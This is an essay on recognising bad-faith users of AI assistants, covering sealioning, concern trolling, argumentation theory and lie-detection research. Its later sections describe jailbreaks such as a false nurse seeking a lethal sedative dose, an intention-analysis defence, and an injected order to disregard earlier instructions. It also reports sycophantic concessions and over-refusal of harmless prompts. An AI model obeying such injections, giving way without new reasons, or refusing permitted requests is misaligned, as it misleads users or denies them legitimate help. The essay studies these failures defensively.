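# How AI assistants should recognize and respond to bad-faith interlocutors

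## What bad faith means, and how an AI assistant's situation differs from a person's

Bad faith in conversation means pretending to have one purpose while pursuing another. For example, someone might ask for reasons they don't intend to consider, or pose as a supporter of a cause in order to damage it. People have always had to deal with this in one another. Now the companies that build AI assistants, which are chatbots that run on large language models, have to decide how the assistants should treat users who may be hiding their real purpose.

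Suppose an assistant has told a user that statins, the common cholesterol drugs, seldom cause serious muscle damage, and the user writes "What is your evidence for that?" for the fourth time. Different users might send this same message for different reasons. A pharmacology student might send it because the earlier answers named no trial she could cite. A patient who took his first tablet this morning might send it because he is frightened and the answers haven't reassured him. A sceptic who has read the opposite might find the evidence thin. A troll, someone who provokes others for amusement, might want to see how long the assistant will keep answering.

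Earlier turns help a little. If "that" refers to a new claim each time, the user has asked four different questions. If the assistant has replied three times with assurances and no studies, the fault is the assistant's. But even a full transcript may fit all four senders, and a sender's honesty doesn't reliably indicate what they need. Naming the best trials and asking which part is unconvincing would help the student and the sceptic, and would do no harm if the sender were the troll. It might fail the patient, who is sincere but may need something other than a fourth list of trials.

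### A gap between professed and real purpose

*"Bad faith" means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, collects dictionary definitions of the term and argues that they require deliberate deception. Soldiers who wave a white flag and then fire are acting in bad faith. So is a company negotiator who meets with a union without intending to compromise. A uniformed soldier who shoots without pretending to surrender is not acting in bad faith, because his enemy can see what he is doing.

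The example of the soldier shows that hostility and bad faith can occur separately. The same is true of bad faith and most other conversational faults, including rudeness. A man who sincerely argues that the moon landings were a hoax is wrong, and if no evidence would change his mind he is also stubborn, but he isn't hiding anything. In a paper on trolling, the philosopher Daniel Munro (2025, in *Internet Trolling*) imagines teasing a film-loving friend by calling her favourite director's last film dull and pretentious, purely to exasperate her. The remark is insincere, but between friends it is harmless fun.

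The stubborn man is the hard case because some definitions do count him as arguing in bad faith. Claeys (2024), in *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment*, quotes Emily Sullivan and colleagues, who define good faith roughly as willingness to change one's views in light of some conceivable evidence. The stubborn man has no such willingness. A commenter under the LessWrong essay proposed a narrower definition, that a debater is in bad faith if he wrongly represents himself as willing to change his mind. Someone replied that he would have to make that representation somehow, and that other people's expectations of him are not enough. The narrower definition fits AI assistants better, because most people who ask one a question make no claim about being open to persuasion, and a user who wants the best case for a view he will hold regardless isn't deceiving anyone.

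Another commenter objected to requiring intent, arguing that people who lie are mostly trying to get out of trouble or win a point, and take care not to notice that they are lying. A test of conscious intent would therefore excuse nearly all of them. This is a reasonable worry about blame. For an assistant, it mainly means that the user's real purpose is harder to know, since it may be unclear even to the user.

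### Four tactics and their names

Sealioning means pursuing someone with polite, repeated demands for evidence or explanation in order to exhaust or provoke them. The word comes from a strip of the webcomic *Wondermark* that David Malki published on 19 September 2014. A woman tells a companion that she could do without sea lions. A sea lion appears and asks for evidence of any negative thing a sea lion has ever done to her. It follows her into her house and keeps asking politely while she tries to have breakfast and to sleep. People came to use the word for a tactic of Gamergate, the 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video-game world. Large numbers of strangers would ask innocent-sounding questions of anyone who criticised the campaign.

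In an essay for a 2017 Berkman Klein Center collection on harmful speech online, Amy Johnson wrote that sealioning uses up the target's patience and makes the target look unreasonable. According to ScienceUpFirst's November 2025 explainer, *Please do not feed Sealioners!*, a target who stops answering seems to have no argument, while one who continues gets tired and eventually snaps or makes a mistake, which the questioner, still calm, can present as proof.

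Not everyone sides with the woman in the comic, who makes a disparaging remark and declines to defend it. Malki replied in Wondermark's *2014 Errata* that the sea lion represents people who choose to behave a certain way, so objecting to it is nothing like prejudice. Still, in March 2026 a reader commenting on *TIL* (2026), a post about the word on the linguistics blog Language Log, felt far more empathy with the sea lion than with either human. Singal, in *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*, objects that "sealioning" is really an accusation of bad faith, which people make endlessly even though such accusations are usually hard to prove, because nobody can see inside another person's head.

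Singal has a point, and Munro's account of assertion strengthens it. On this account, people expect one another to assert only what they know, so "How do you know that?" is a legitimate challenge to any assertion. A first request for evidence is therefore always reasonable. Later requests can become sealioning, depending on how the questioner treats the answers. Claeys looks for a person who receives clear information, refuses to acknowledge it, and repeats the question in slightly different words. An assistant can look for that pattern in the text without guessing the user's motives, although the frightened patient may show it too.

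Claeys also drops the requirement of bad intent. Her example is a 2020 Belgian television interview in which the host asked the Belgian-Iranian actress and playwright Sachli Gholamalizad several times whether her experiences of racism were real. The host seemed eager to learn and thanked her for her insights. Claeys still counts this as sealioning, and as harassment, because it wore Gholamalizad down and cast doubt on her in public, and because a man preparing that interview should have known better. The argument has force when the target is a person. But under this definition, calling something sealioning no longer indicates the speaker's motive, and an argument based on the target's exhaustion does not easily apply to a machine.

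Concern trolling means posing as a sympathizer with worries in order to undermine the position one claims to share. A definition on Nyhan's political blog (2007) describes a concern troll as someone who posts in forums devoted to their declared point of view and tries to sway the group while claiming to share its goals. In 2006, an aide to Charles Bass, a Republican congressman from New Hampshire, used a false name on liberal blogs to pose as a supporter of Paul Hodes, the Democrat who went on to defeat Bass. The aide said he worried that Democrats might be wasting their money because Bass was unbeatable.

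"Just asking questions" means phrasing a claim as a question and then, when challenged, denying having made the claim. For example, someone might say, "I'm not saying the moon landing was a hoax, I'm only asking why the flag moves." A curious twelve-year-old might also ask about the flag, and the answer is the same for both of them. A rod held the flag out, and the flag swung when the astronauts handled it.

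In a Gish gallop, a debater makes more claims than an opponent can rebut in the time available. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who spent years opposing creationism in American schools, named it after the creationist debater Duane Gish. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) describes formal debates in which the creationist ran on for 45 minutes or an hour. "There are no transitional forms" takes a few seconds to assert and far longer to correct, and a listener who hears several such claims corrected still wonders about the one that wasn't. Scott proposed instead a format of ten minutes on a single topic, five for rebuttal and two for a reply.

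The gallop need not be in bad faith. Scott's later description, which the National Center for Science Education quoted in 2023, covers information "accurate or not", and a user who pastes thirty claims from a video into a chat window may believe every one. An assistant can rebut all thirty in under a minute, but the reader probably won't have time to get through thirty rebuttals, so Scott's advice to take one topic at a time still applies.

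### Four problems that share a label

Discussions of difficult users tend to merge four problems, only two of which necessarily involve pretence.

One form of bad faith is insincere argument, as when a user asks for the statin trials with no intention of weighing them. The user's points may still be good, because sincerity depends on what the speaker thinks of the arguments, not on the arguments' own properties, as Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024) argue in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*. Insincere argument usually just wastes effort, and the assistant can deal with it through the content of its replies by answering the point properly once, referring back to that answer, and no longer trying to win the user over.

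A user may instead keep insisting that the assistant is wrong about statins without giving a reason. This is manipulative persistence if the user aims to wear down the assistant's resistance, but many people who press in this way simply believe they are right. The danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. If the assistant gives way, a sincere user leaves with a false belief about a drug. The assistant should change its answer only in response to new reasons or information.

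Another form of bad faith is lying about one's purpose. For example, a user who is not a nurse claims to be one and asks what dose of a sedative stops a person's breathing. Such a claim can serve as a jailbreak, an attempt to get help that the model's rules forbid. Unlike a sea lion, this user badly wants the answer and will read it carefully. She may be courteous throughout, and any harm would fall on someone outside the conversation. An assistant that cannot check the claim has to weigh the harm someone lying could do with the information against its value to real nurses.

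Finally, abuse covers insults, threats and degrading messages aimed at the assistant. People who send them usually don't hide their intent. Better evidence will not help, so the assistant should limit what it will go along with, and can end the conversation if necessary.

A developer who treats all of this as one problem will make predictable mistakes. If the model takes repetition as the warning sign, it will answer the frightened patient curtly and accept the request of the false nurse, who asks once and says thank you. A model that looks for bad temper instead will treat a sincere programmer as suspect for swearing at it when the code it wrote still doesn't run.

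### What changes when the target is an AI assistant

Most writing about sealioning concerns harm to a person. Claeys identifies a political goal, to keep the target from acting, and an epistemic one, to undermine her authority. A game developer who answers every commenter gives up time she needed for her own work, so the questioning functions as a filibuster. Malki has said he wanted to criticise the idea that any patient stranger is entitled to as much of someone's attention as he likes. But an AI assistant's user is more or less entitled to its attention, because the product is meant to provide it.

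A language model also doesn't get tired. It computes its fourth reply the same way as its first, from the text of the conversation so far, and the company can run other conversations at the same time. So answering again is a realistic option for a model, but not for the woman trying to sleep. Repetition can still lead a model to a wrong answer. Three rounds of objections become part of the input for its next reply, and a model whose training rewarded pleasing people may concede on the fourth round what it rightly denied on the first.

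Each reply costs the service's operator money for processor time and electricity, and replies in a long conversation generally cost more than those in a short one because the model has more text to process. But the expense depends on volume, so an honest user with a 300-page contract may cost the operator more than a troll. A usage cap can control the expense without anyone having to guess at users' motives.

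Most chats with an assistant also have no audience. ScienceUpFirst says that sealioning relies on one, and advises targets to call out the tactic so that onlookers recognise it. In a private chat, only the user would hear the accusation, and the user may be a student asking sincerely. Claeys allows that the audience can be imaginary, or can be the victim herself as she comes to doubt her own credibility, but in either case the questioner has little to gain from a chatbot.

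Some bots, such as Grok on the social network X, answer in public threads, where a concern troll or a galloper can use their replies to influence other readers. Users can also make any private chat public by posting a screenshot, and they choose where to crop it. Trolls, as Munro describes them, want a heated reaction to amuse themselves or onlookers who are in on the joke. An absurd or offensive reply from an assistant would also serve that purpose. In public, an assistant has to write for people who will see only one exchange, which is a reason to make each answer accurate and civil on its own, whoever asked.

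An assistant usually has less information about the other party than a human target would. Munro notes that deception is easier online because the pretender has to keep it up only in text, without voice or body language that could expose it. But a suspicious forum reader can at least look up a stranger's old posts or notice that forty new accounts have arrived in an hour. A model typically has access to one conversation, perhaps with some stored notes about the user and whatever the business deploying it has supplied. It often cannot confirm that a user who claims to be a nurse is one. It generally cannot tell whether the same person made the same request from another account ten minutes ago, or opened a new chat after a refusal. The company that runs the service may be able to see such patterns, so some kinds of bad faith are a job for its monitoring, while the model deals with the message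 it has received.

The largest difference is probably scale. A tired person who snaps at an honest student wrongs one student, but a model's way of answering works more like a rule, because a vast number of people send the same model the same words. If its developer trains it to treat a fourth request for evidence as sealioning, every student, patient and sceptic who asks a fourth time gets a cold reply. The share of senders who really are trolls (the base rate) therefore matters more than how any one of them comes across. Credulity also does harm at scale, since a false story that gets one user dangerous help may well work for everyone who copies it.

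## How insincere argument works

Sealioning is hard to object to as it happens because each question, taken alone, is one a careful person might ask. Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another, explains fairly precisely how a series of acceptable questions can add up to a worthless conversation. Much of the explanation depends on what kind of conversation the participants think they are having.

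### Kinds of conversation and the hidden shift

In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted conversations that involve argument into six types. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, defines each type by the situation that gives rise to it, what the participants want, and what the conversation as a whole is for. When a patient asks a pharmacist about the side effects of statins, one person has information that the other needs, and the conversation is information-seeking. Two doctors who disagree about how common muscle pain is, and who each try to win the other over, are having a persuasion dialogue. If neither knows and they go through the trial data together to settle it, they are conducting an inquiry. A health service and a drug company haggling over the price have conflicting interests and want a deal, so theirs is a negotiation.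 A couple shouting about whether he took his tablet are having a quarrel, in which each mainly wants to hit out at the other. (The sixth type is deliberation, in which people decide together what to do.)

A remark that is appropriate in one type of dialogue can be out of place in another. Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, give the example of a threat. A drug company can reasonably threaten to walk away from a negotiation, but a threat is no reason to believe a claim about muscle pain.

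Conversations often change type partway through, usually without harm. In an example Walton repeats, two people working out how to hang a picture stop to negotiate who will fetch the hammer and who will look for a nail. The negotiation helps get the picture hung. But if a union and an employer negotiating over pay start insulting each other, the quarrel may wreck the negotiation and lead to a strike. Krabbe and van Laar, summarising Walton's theory, give three conditions for a legitimate change. The new conversation must serve the purpose of the old one, the speaker must make the change clear, and the other party must agree to it, at least tacitly.

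Sealioning fails on all three counts. The questioner appears to ask for information but uses the exchange to quarrel, which does nothing for the original purpose. He doesn't announce the change, so the target has no chance to agree to it, and this concealment makes the exchange bad faith rather than just a quarrel.

Krabbe and van Laar also discuss a kind of conversation, described by Aristotle, in which a layman questions a supposed expert to find out whether he really is one. Much of what people do with a new chatbot is probably this kind of testing. A user testing one may have no opinion on the subject, concede nothing, and go back over the same points looking for a contradiction. This would be maddening between two people trying to settle a disagreement, but it is how an examiner is supposed to behave.

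### The rules, and whom they bind

In *A code of conduct for reasonable discussants*, the argumentation scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst (2010) set out ten rules for what they call a critical discussion, a persuasion dialogue whose participants want to resolve their disagreement on the merits. Four of the rules matter most here.

- **Freedom:** discussants may not stop each other from advancing a view or from questioning one.
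- **Burden of proof:** anyone who advances a view must defend it when asked.
- **Relevance:** the defence must consist of arguments, and the arguments must bear on the view in question.
- **Accepting the outcome:** a failed defence obliges the defender to give up the view, and a successful one obliges the doubter to give up the doubt.

These ten rules demand more of the person answering than of the person asking. The freedom rule protects the questioner, and the person answering bears the burden of proof. The relevance rule applies only to defences, so a questioner can keep raising side issues without breaking it. Another rule does, however, forbid attacking a view that nobody has put forward.

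The questioner's main obligation is therefore to accept a successful defence, but this is hard to enforce. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, point out that a disagreement remains unresolved unless both parties agree on whether the defence succeeded. This lets a questioner continue indefinitely by never agreeing. Two people talking have no judge to settle the matter. Courts do, and they also apply the principle of *res judicata*, under which nobody may reopen a decided issue without a new fact (ICAR, *Conditions of Discussion*).

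Van Laar and Krabbe (2011), in *The burden of criticism*, try to correct the imbalance. In their example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure, and Bruce asks why she doubts it. Van Laar and Krabbe think his question is a good one, though someone might accuse him of dodging. He still has to defend his claim, but if Wilma explains her doubt, he will know what to address. She might say, for instance, that arsenic could be replacing phosphorus. Van Laar and Krabbe call a bare "why?" a pure challenge, and a challenge that includes a possible reason for doubt a bound challenge.

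They propose only that Wilma should explain her doubt if she can. Many people have doubts they can't explain, and the frightened patient who keeps asking about his tablets may be one of them. So even several pure challenges are weak evidence of anything.

### How sealioning exploits the rules

Amy Johnson's essay, which Claeys quotes, describes sealioning as persistent questioning combined with a loudly proclaimed commitment to reasonable debate. The questions are often about basic facts, information the questioner could easily look up, or side issues.

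Persistent questioning works because asking a question takes much less effort than answering it. Typing "How do you know?" takes a second, while a good answer may take half an hour of finding and reading studies. If that answer contains three claims, the questioner can ask how the target knows each of them. The questioner's professed commitment to debate makes it awkward for the target to refuse, since the target really does have a burden of proof and would seem to be shirking it.

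Berenstain (2016), in *Epistemic Exploitation*, analyses this burden in a narrower setting, where privileged people press members of marginalised groups to explain the oppression they face. Explaining is unpaid and often distressing work, and it takes time from other things. In one of her invented cases, a graduate student called Summer says that sexism played a part in her department's decision to give all the available fellowships to men. Dean, a fellow student, demands an explanation. She tells him that known harassers sit on the committee, that it rarely gives merit fellowships to women, and that some of its members have harassed her. Dean replies that she has misread her experiences and is bitter about losing. His reply dismisses her explanation and pressures her to give another, because if she says nothing he will appear to have won.

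Berenstain explains why silence looks like defeat. A real objection calls for an answer from the person who made the claim. When an objection rests on a misunderstanding, the objector needs to find out what the claim means. Presenting the misunderstanding as an objection shifts that work to the target.

This distinction is useful but hard to apply from inside a dispute, where each side tends to think the other has misunderstood. Berenstain's example is easy partly because she stipulates the facts. Dean also claims that the fellowships went to the best candidates. In a real department someone could check that claim against the files, but nobody would if Summer could dismiss it as a misunderstanding.

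An AI assistant can answer repeatedly with little effort, but each new answer adds claims that may be wrong. The risk is greater if the assistant strains to say something new.

The next weakness concerns the burden of proof, which shifts between speakers in a healthy discussion. Walton distinguishes a global burden, which stays fixed throughout, from local burdens, which pass back and forth as people make particular claims. In a dialogue he adapts from the computer scientist Henry Prakken, Paul says that his car is safe, and when Olga asks why, he says that it has an airbag. She accepts that, but says that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Olga has now made a claim of her own, which Paul attacks by saying that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Paul still has the global burden of showing that his car is safe, but Olga has also had to defend a claim.

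Someone who responds to every answer with "And how do you know that?" never has to defend anything, because they have made no claim to refute. The burden of proof stays with the other person for the whole exchange.

The last weakness is that nothing compels the questioner to take an answer in. Theorists keep track of a discussion by listing each person's commitments, meaning the statements that he or she has publicly accepted and must either stand by or withdraw. On Walton's definition, one person rationally persuades another of a claim only if four conditions hold:

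1. The other person does not already accept the claim.
2. The first person presents an argument for it, with premises P1 to Pn.
3. The other person accepts every one of those premises.
4. The argument is valid by the standards they agreed on at the start.

A person who accepts nothing can't be rationally persuaded of anything, because the third condition always fails. Offering a better study doesn't help, because the questioner can decline to accept that one too.

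### A worked example

The following conversation seems to begin as an honest inquiry, but it goes wrong at an identifiable point. A user asks an assistant how anyone knows that people landed on the Moon.

| Turn | What happens | The user's commitments | The assistant's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks how anyone knows that people landed on the Moon. | None | None |
| 2 | The assistant answers that Apollo crews left reflectors there, and that observatories still bounce lasers off them. | None | People landed; the reflectors are evidence of it |
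| 3 | The user objects that a robot could have delivered them, since Soviet rovers carried reflectors too. | Robots can deliver reflectors | Unchanged |
| 4 | The assistant grants this, and adds that a NASA orbiter has photographed the landing craft and the astronauts' tracks. | Unchanged | People landed; reflectors alone don't prove it; the photographs are better evidence |
| 5 | The user says that NASA would naturally back up its own story, and asks for pictures from another country. | Adds: NASA's pictures aren't enough; another country's would count for something | Unchanged |
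| 6 | The assistant answers that India's Chandrayaan-2 orbiter has photographed the Apollo 11 landing site. | Unchanged | Adds: another country has pictures |
| 7 | The user says that anyone can fake a picture. | Adds: no picture counts, which conflicts with turn 5 | Unchanged |
| 8 | The assistant asks what evidence would count. | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 9 | The user says that he is only asking, that it isn't his job to say what would count, and that he is still waiting for some evidence. | Adds: he has received no evidence, which is false | Unchanged |

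Up to turn 6 the user does nothing wrong, and his turn 3 is excellent. He points out a real gap between the reflectors and the conclusion, so the assistant can respond with evidence that a robotic delivery wouldn't explain. The assistant also behaves well, giving up the weaker argument while keeping the conclusion. In turn 5 the user is sceptical but fair, and he sets a standard the assistant can try to meet.

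At turn 7 the user moves the goalposts. He asked for foreign pictures, and when he gets one, he rules out pictures altogether. People may change their minds about what counts as evidence. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, observes that someone who never retracts anything, even under pressure from cogent arguments, is hardly reasonable, but that frequent retractions at critical points can disrupt a discussion. The user drops his standard without mentioning that he ever held it. The inquiry could have continued if he had said he was wrong to ask for pictures and explained why.

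At turn 8, the assistant asks the same sort of question that Bruce asked Wilma. The user is right at turn 9 that whoever makes a claim has to defend it, but the assistant has been doing so, and asking what would count as evidence is part of the defence. By refusing to say, the user ensures that no answer can succeed. By saying that he is still waiting, he treats the reflectors and both sets of pictures as if the assistant had never mentioned them, which puts the burden of proof back where it was at turn 1.

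Krabbe and van Laar find a similar character in Aristotle, who complained about the "peevish" answerer. This man won't grant a general statement, however many examples of it he has accepted, and he won't offer an objection to it either. Aristotle was writing about face-to-face debates with fixed roles, and his peevish man answered the questions, whereas the one in the argument about the Moon asks them.

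The table doesn't show whether the user is acting in bad faith. He may be a troll. He may also distrust every government and have realized at turn 7 that no photograph would convince him, in which case he is stubborn and rather careless about what he said two messages earlier, but sincere. Or he may be a teacher testing how the assistant handles a difficult student.

### The case against diagnosing motives

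There is an old tradition of advice against saying, at turn 9, that the user never wanted an answer. The principle of charity usually means reading what other people say in the most reasonable way their words allow. Levi Hedge's *Elements of Logick* (1838), which ICAR's *Rules* reproduces in part, contains a strict version for debaters. Each should assume that the other knows as much and wants the truth as much as he does, and neither has the right to accuse the other of "indirect motives".

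There is a practical reason for Hedge's rule. Even if the user was trolling from the beginning, his point about the Soviet rovers was correct. An assistant that had identified him as a troll at turn 3 and stopped engaging would have been left defending a weak argument.

An accusation of bad faith is also an ad hominem, an attack on the speaker instead of the argument. Theorists call an ad hominem circumstantial when it casts suspicion on the speaker's motives. Van Eemeren and Garssen report a series of experiments, begun in 1996, in which people read short invented dialogues and rated contributions in them from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Contributions that shifted the burden of proof averaged 2.37 and personal abuse averaged 2.91, but circumstantial attacks averaged 3.89, just below the neutral midpoint of 4. Legitimate personal criticism, included for comparison, averaged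 5.29. People could evidently distinguish circumstantial attacks from legitimate criticism but were fairly tolerant of them, which suggests that an unfounded accusation of bad faith is one of the easier fallacies to get away with.

An accusation of bad faith can itself be a tactic. It turns a discussion of evidence into a quarrel about a person, without the other party's agreement, and the accuser no longer has to defend the original claim. The accused has no good reply, because a troll would also deny the charge, and asking again for evidence looks like more sealioning. The target of sealioning is in much the same double bind, losing whether they answer or refuse.

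Singal considers the sea lion in the original comic mostly the good guy, because it politely challenges what he regards as a heinous view of a whole species. His reading is more persuasive for the opening panels than for the later ones, where the sea lion is in the woman's house at night. But the word "sealioning" covers the behavior in all the panels, so someone who wants to avoid a fair question can apply it to the first request as easily as to the twentieth.

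Even Claeys, who takes sealioning seriously as a form of harassment, describes a case where applying the label would do damage. She imagines a feminist game developer who, during the Gamergate campaign, gets a message from another feminist about unethical practices in the industry. Several commentators thought there were real malpractices to discuss. The message might look much like the hundreds of hostile ones around it, and the developer would lose something by dismissing it with the rest.

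The most serious reply to this is that unlimited charity gives the sea lion what he wants. Aristotle thought that peevish behaviour sometimes makes it necessary to attack the speaker rather than the thesis. Krabbe and van Laar think modern theorists can learn from this, because they have written rules for rational participants and need to say more about how to treat those who are not rational. Claeys likewise recommends that targets expose the sea lion's motivations, and hopes that having a word for the tactic will make this easier.

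A limit is needed, but Claeys's own best example suggests that it doesn't have to depend on motive. She imagines someone in the studio audience interrupting the Belgian television interview to say that the guest need not answer, and to point out the answers she had already given and the host had ignored. This would work just as well if the host meant no harm, which Claeys believes was the case. An assistant that declines to answer a question for a fourth time can similarly say that it has already answered, without judging the user's motive.

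Another reply is that a speaker's honesty is sometimes part of the argument. Van Eemeren and Garssen consider it perfectly reasonable to challenge people personally when they wrongly present themselves as experts. By the same logic, the self-described nurse who asks about a lethal dose has offered her profession as a reason, so an assistant can ask whether that reason is good enough without changing the subject. But this exception is easy to abuse. In two experiments that van Eemeren and Garssen describe, people found abusive attacks substantially less unreasonable when the attacks looked like a response to someone posing as an authority. The Moon user hasn't said who he is, and none of his arguments depends on it.

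### What can be observed and what must be inferred

Anyone who reads the Moon conversation can check that the user asked for foreign pictures, got one, and then rejected pictures in general. They can also check that he refused to say what would count as evidence, and whether a question repeats an earlier one or an objection comes with a reason. But they have to infer his purpose, and how often such inferences are right is an empirical question.

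Judging conduct also takes some interpretation. Van Eemeren and Garssen acknowledge that some moves are neither clearly sound nor clearly fallacious, and that standards vary with the setting. For example, asking whether a witness is reliable is proper in a criminal trial but would be inappropriate in an academic debate.

A mistake about conduct is much easier to correct than a mistake about motive. Suppose the assistant says that the user asked for pictures from another country and that it supplied one. He can reply that he meant pictures clear enough to show footprints, and the assistant can check turn 5 to see whether that is a fair reading. If the assistant says instead that he never wanted an answer, he can't point to anything in the conversation in his defence.

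## How accurately bad faith can be detected, and what a suspicion is worth

Suspecting a user of bad faith means guessing at a purpose that nobody else can see, and usually nobody finds out whether the guess was right. Psychologists who study lying can check such guesses, because they tell some volunteers to lie or tell the truth and ask others to judge which is which. Bad faith doesn't always involve a lie, but these experiments are probably the best evidence on how well people see through pretence.

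### Detecting lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements by strangers, usually on video and just under a minute long. About half the statements were lies, so random guessing would score about 50%. The judges averaged 54%, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

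There is little sign that a few experts are much more accurate than the average. The best of 292 groups scored 73% and the worst 31%, but once Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance, the groups' true scores had a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a paper on trust and lie detection, cites evidence that individuals also differ very little in accuracy.

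People do vary in how suspicious they are. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Trusting people make different mistakes from distrustful ones, but not noticeably fewer. So telling people to be more suspicious would probably help them catch more liars but also make them disbelieve more honest speakers.

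Bond and DePaulo are reluctant to call people bad at detecting lies. On average, the judges found lies less believable than truths by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than about 60% of those studied in social psychology. This is a fair defence of human perception in general, but it doesn't help much in judging one particular user, because a person who is right 54% of the time shouldn't accuse anyone based on an impression.

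The mistakes also follow a pattern. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed came across as less honest. Bond and DePaulo explain this by the popular image of the liar as nervous and tormented, which can also fit a truthful person with a lot at stake, such as the frightened patient who keeps asking about his statins.

These figures don't transfer directly to chatbots. The judges saw one short clip of a stranger and couldn't check any facts, whereas a long chat may contain contradictions that a careful reader can find. But the judges could usually hear the speaker, which helps people detect lies. The bigger difference is that a sealion may never lie. A question like "What is your evidence for that?" is neither true nor false, so the assistant can only guess why the person is asking it.

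People generally start by believing what they hear. *In their own words*, a study of people whom fraudsters had deceived or nearly deceived, gives a good reason for this habit: most people tell the truth most of the time.

### Detecting hostility and bad faith in writing

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, predicting whether an online conversation will end in a personal attack. A team led by Justine Zhang introduced the task in 2018, using discussions between Wikipedia editors. Later work mostly uses Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 conversations from the forum, half of which ended with a comment that a moderator removed for rudeness. Each model received a conversation one comment at a time and could flag it at any point before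 the last comment.

The most accurate model, Gemma2 9B, correctly classified 71% of the conversations. It flagged 76% of those that ended badly, but also 34% of those that stayed civil.

*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) had nine volunteers play a game in which they predicted whether each of 84 conversations would turn nasty. By the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate overall as the best model, but they raised false alarms in only 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with the model's 36.2%. In exchange, they missed 44% of the conversations that did turn nasty.

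The volunteers raised alarms at lower levels of tension than the model did (by the model's own estimate), so they weren't simply waiting for stronger evidence. Unlike the model, they held back mostly when a heated exchange was about to cool down. Kim and colleagues built a rough imitation of this. Before raising an alarm, the system generates ten possible next replies, and it waits if more than seven of them look calm. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% and overall accuracy stayed the same, although the system also missed more of the real attacks. Nine volunteers is a small sample, but the result fits ordinary experience. A tense message is weak evidence about where a conversation is going, and the next message often makes the direction clear.

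Hostility isn't the same as bad faith, so a system that predicts rudeness could flag the victim of sealioning instead of the sealion. When a polite sealion provokes the target into snapping and the moderator removes the target's comment, the system learns to predict the victim's outburst.

*In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. It used replies to posts on X by large news outlets and US government agencies. Two people labelled 397 of the replies as good or bad faith, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed 88% of the time, for a kappa of 0.64 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). Given the same criteria, ChatGPT-4 matched the final human label for 89% of the replies. It flagged 252 of the 271 bad-faith replies (93%) and wrongly flagged 23 of the 126 good-faith ones (18%).

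This is a respectable result, but it mostly measures visible conduct. The criteria for bad faith include sarcasm, personal attacks, changing the subject and dismissing data. One example, a reply to a NASA launch announcement, mocks the astronauts' age and recommends sending a nurse along. The reply is rude, but it involves no pretense. A sealion's courteous question might well pass as good faith, because a respectful tone and constructive inquiry count towards it. ChatGPT-4's flags are also counted as correct when they match the judgment of two or three readers, who couldn't ask the writer what he intended.

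It may also be a mistake to look for a type of person. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng et al., 2017) found that ordinary people troll in some situations. If so, a clean record doesn't guarantee that a user is sincere today, and a user who was trolling last week may have a real question now.

Researchers seem to have barely tested whether people or models can detect sealioning itself, or concern trolling, so nobody can yet say how accurate a sealioning detector is. A proper test would be hard to build. Researchers would need whole conversations, because no single question amounts to sealioning, and they would have to know what each questioner really wanted. The method of the lie experiments might work, with some volunteers asking sincerely and others instructed to wear the other party down.

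### Asking a model to state the user's purpose

Researchers have done much more work on detecting dangerous requests. One popular idea is intention analysis, in which a model first states what the user is probably trying to achieve and then answers accordingly. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a defence against jailbreaks, which often hide a harmful question inside a long role-play or story.

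The method has two steps and requires no retraining. The first step prompts the model to identify the "essential intention" behind the user's message, paying attention to safety, ethics and legality. Given a page of role-play, the model might write "the user wants to know how to rob a bank". The second step prompts the model to answer the original message with that intention in mind, while keeping to its safety policy.

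Intention analysis worked very well on the models of the time. It cut the average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, from 79% to under 3%.

It's less clear that the model succeeded by understanding the user. Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with a meaningless placeholder, and in another test with random words. The defence got weaker, but fewer than 10% of the attacks succeeded, far below the rate without the defence. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than a correct reading of the user's purpose. Zhang and colleagues point to the format of the exchange, and the reminder about safety policy in the second step presumably helps. A correct reading also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. One model, MPT-30B-Chat, identified nearly all the harmful intentions and still gave harmful answers about 19% of the time.

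The method also makes some models refuse more harmless requests. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. With intention analysis, Mistral 7B's refusals of these prompts rose from 9% to 36%, and Llama 2 7B's rose from 40% to 100%. Llama 2 also refused every harmful request in a separate test, so it wasn't distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in these tests. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) likewise reports high refusal rates on harmless instructions. These models are old and small, and current ones may well do better, but the results resemble those of the lie experiments, where more suspicion meant more mistakes about honest people.

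The text under analysis can also interfere with the analysis. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) shows that a jailbreak can include an order to disregard earlier instructions, and that the model analyzing it may obey the order instead of describing it.

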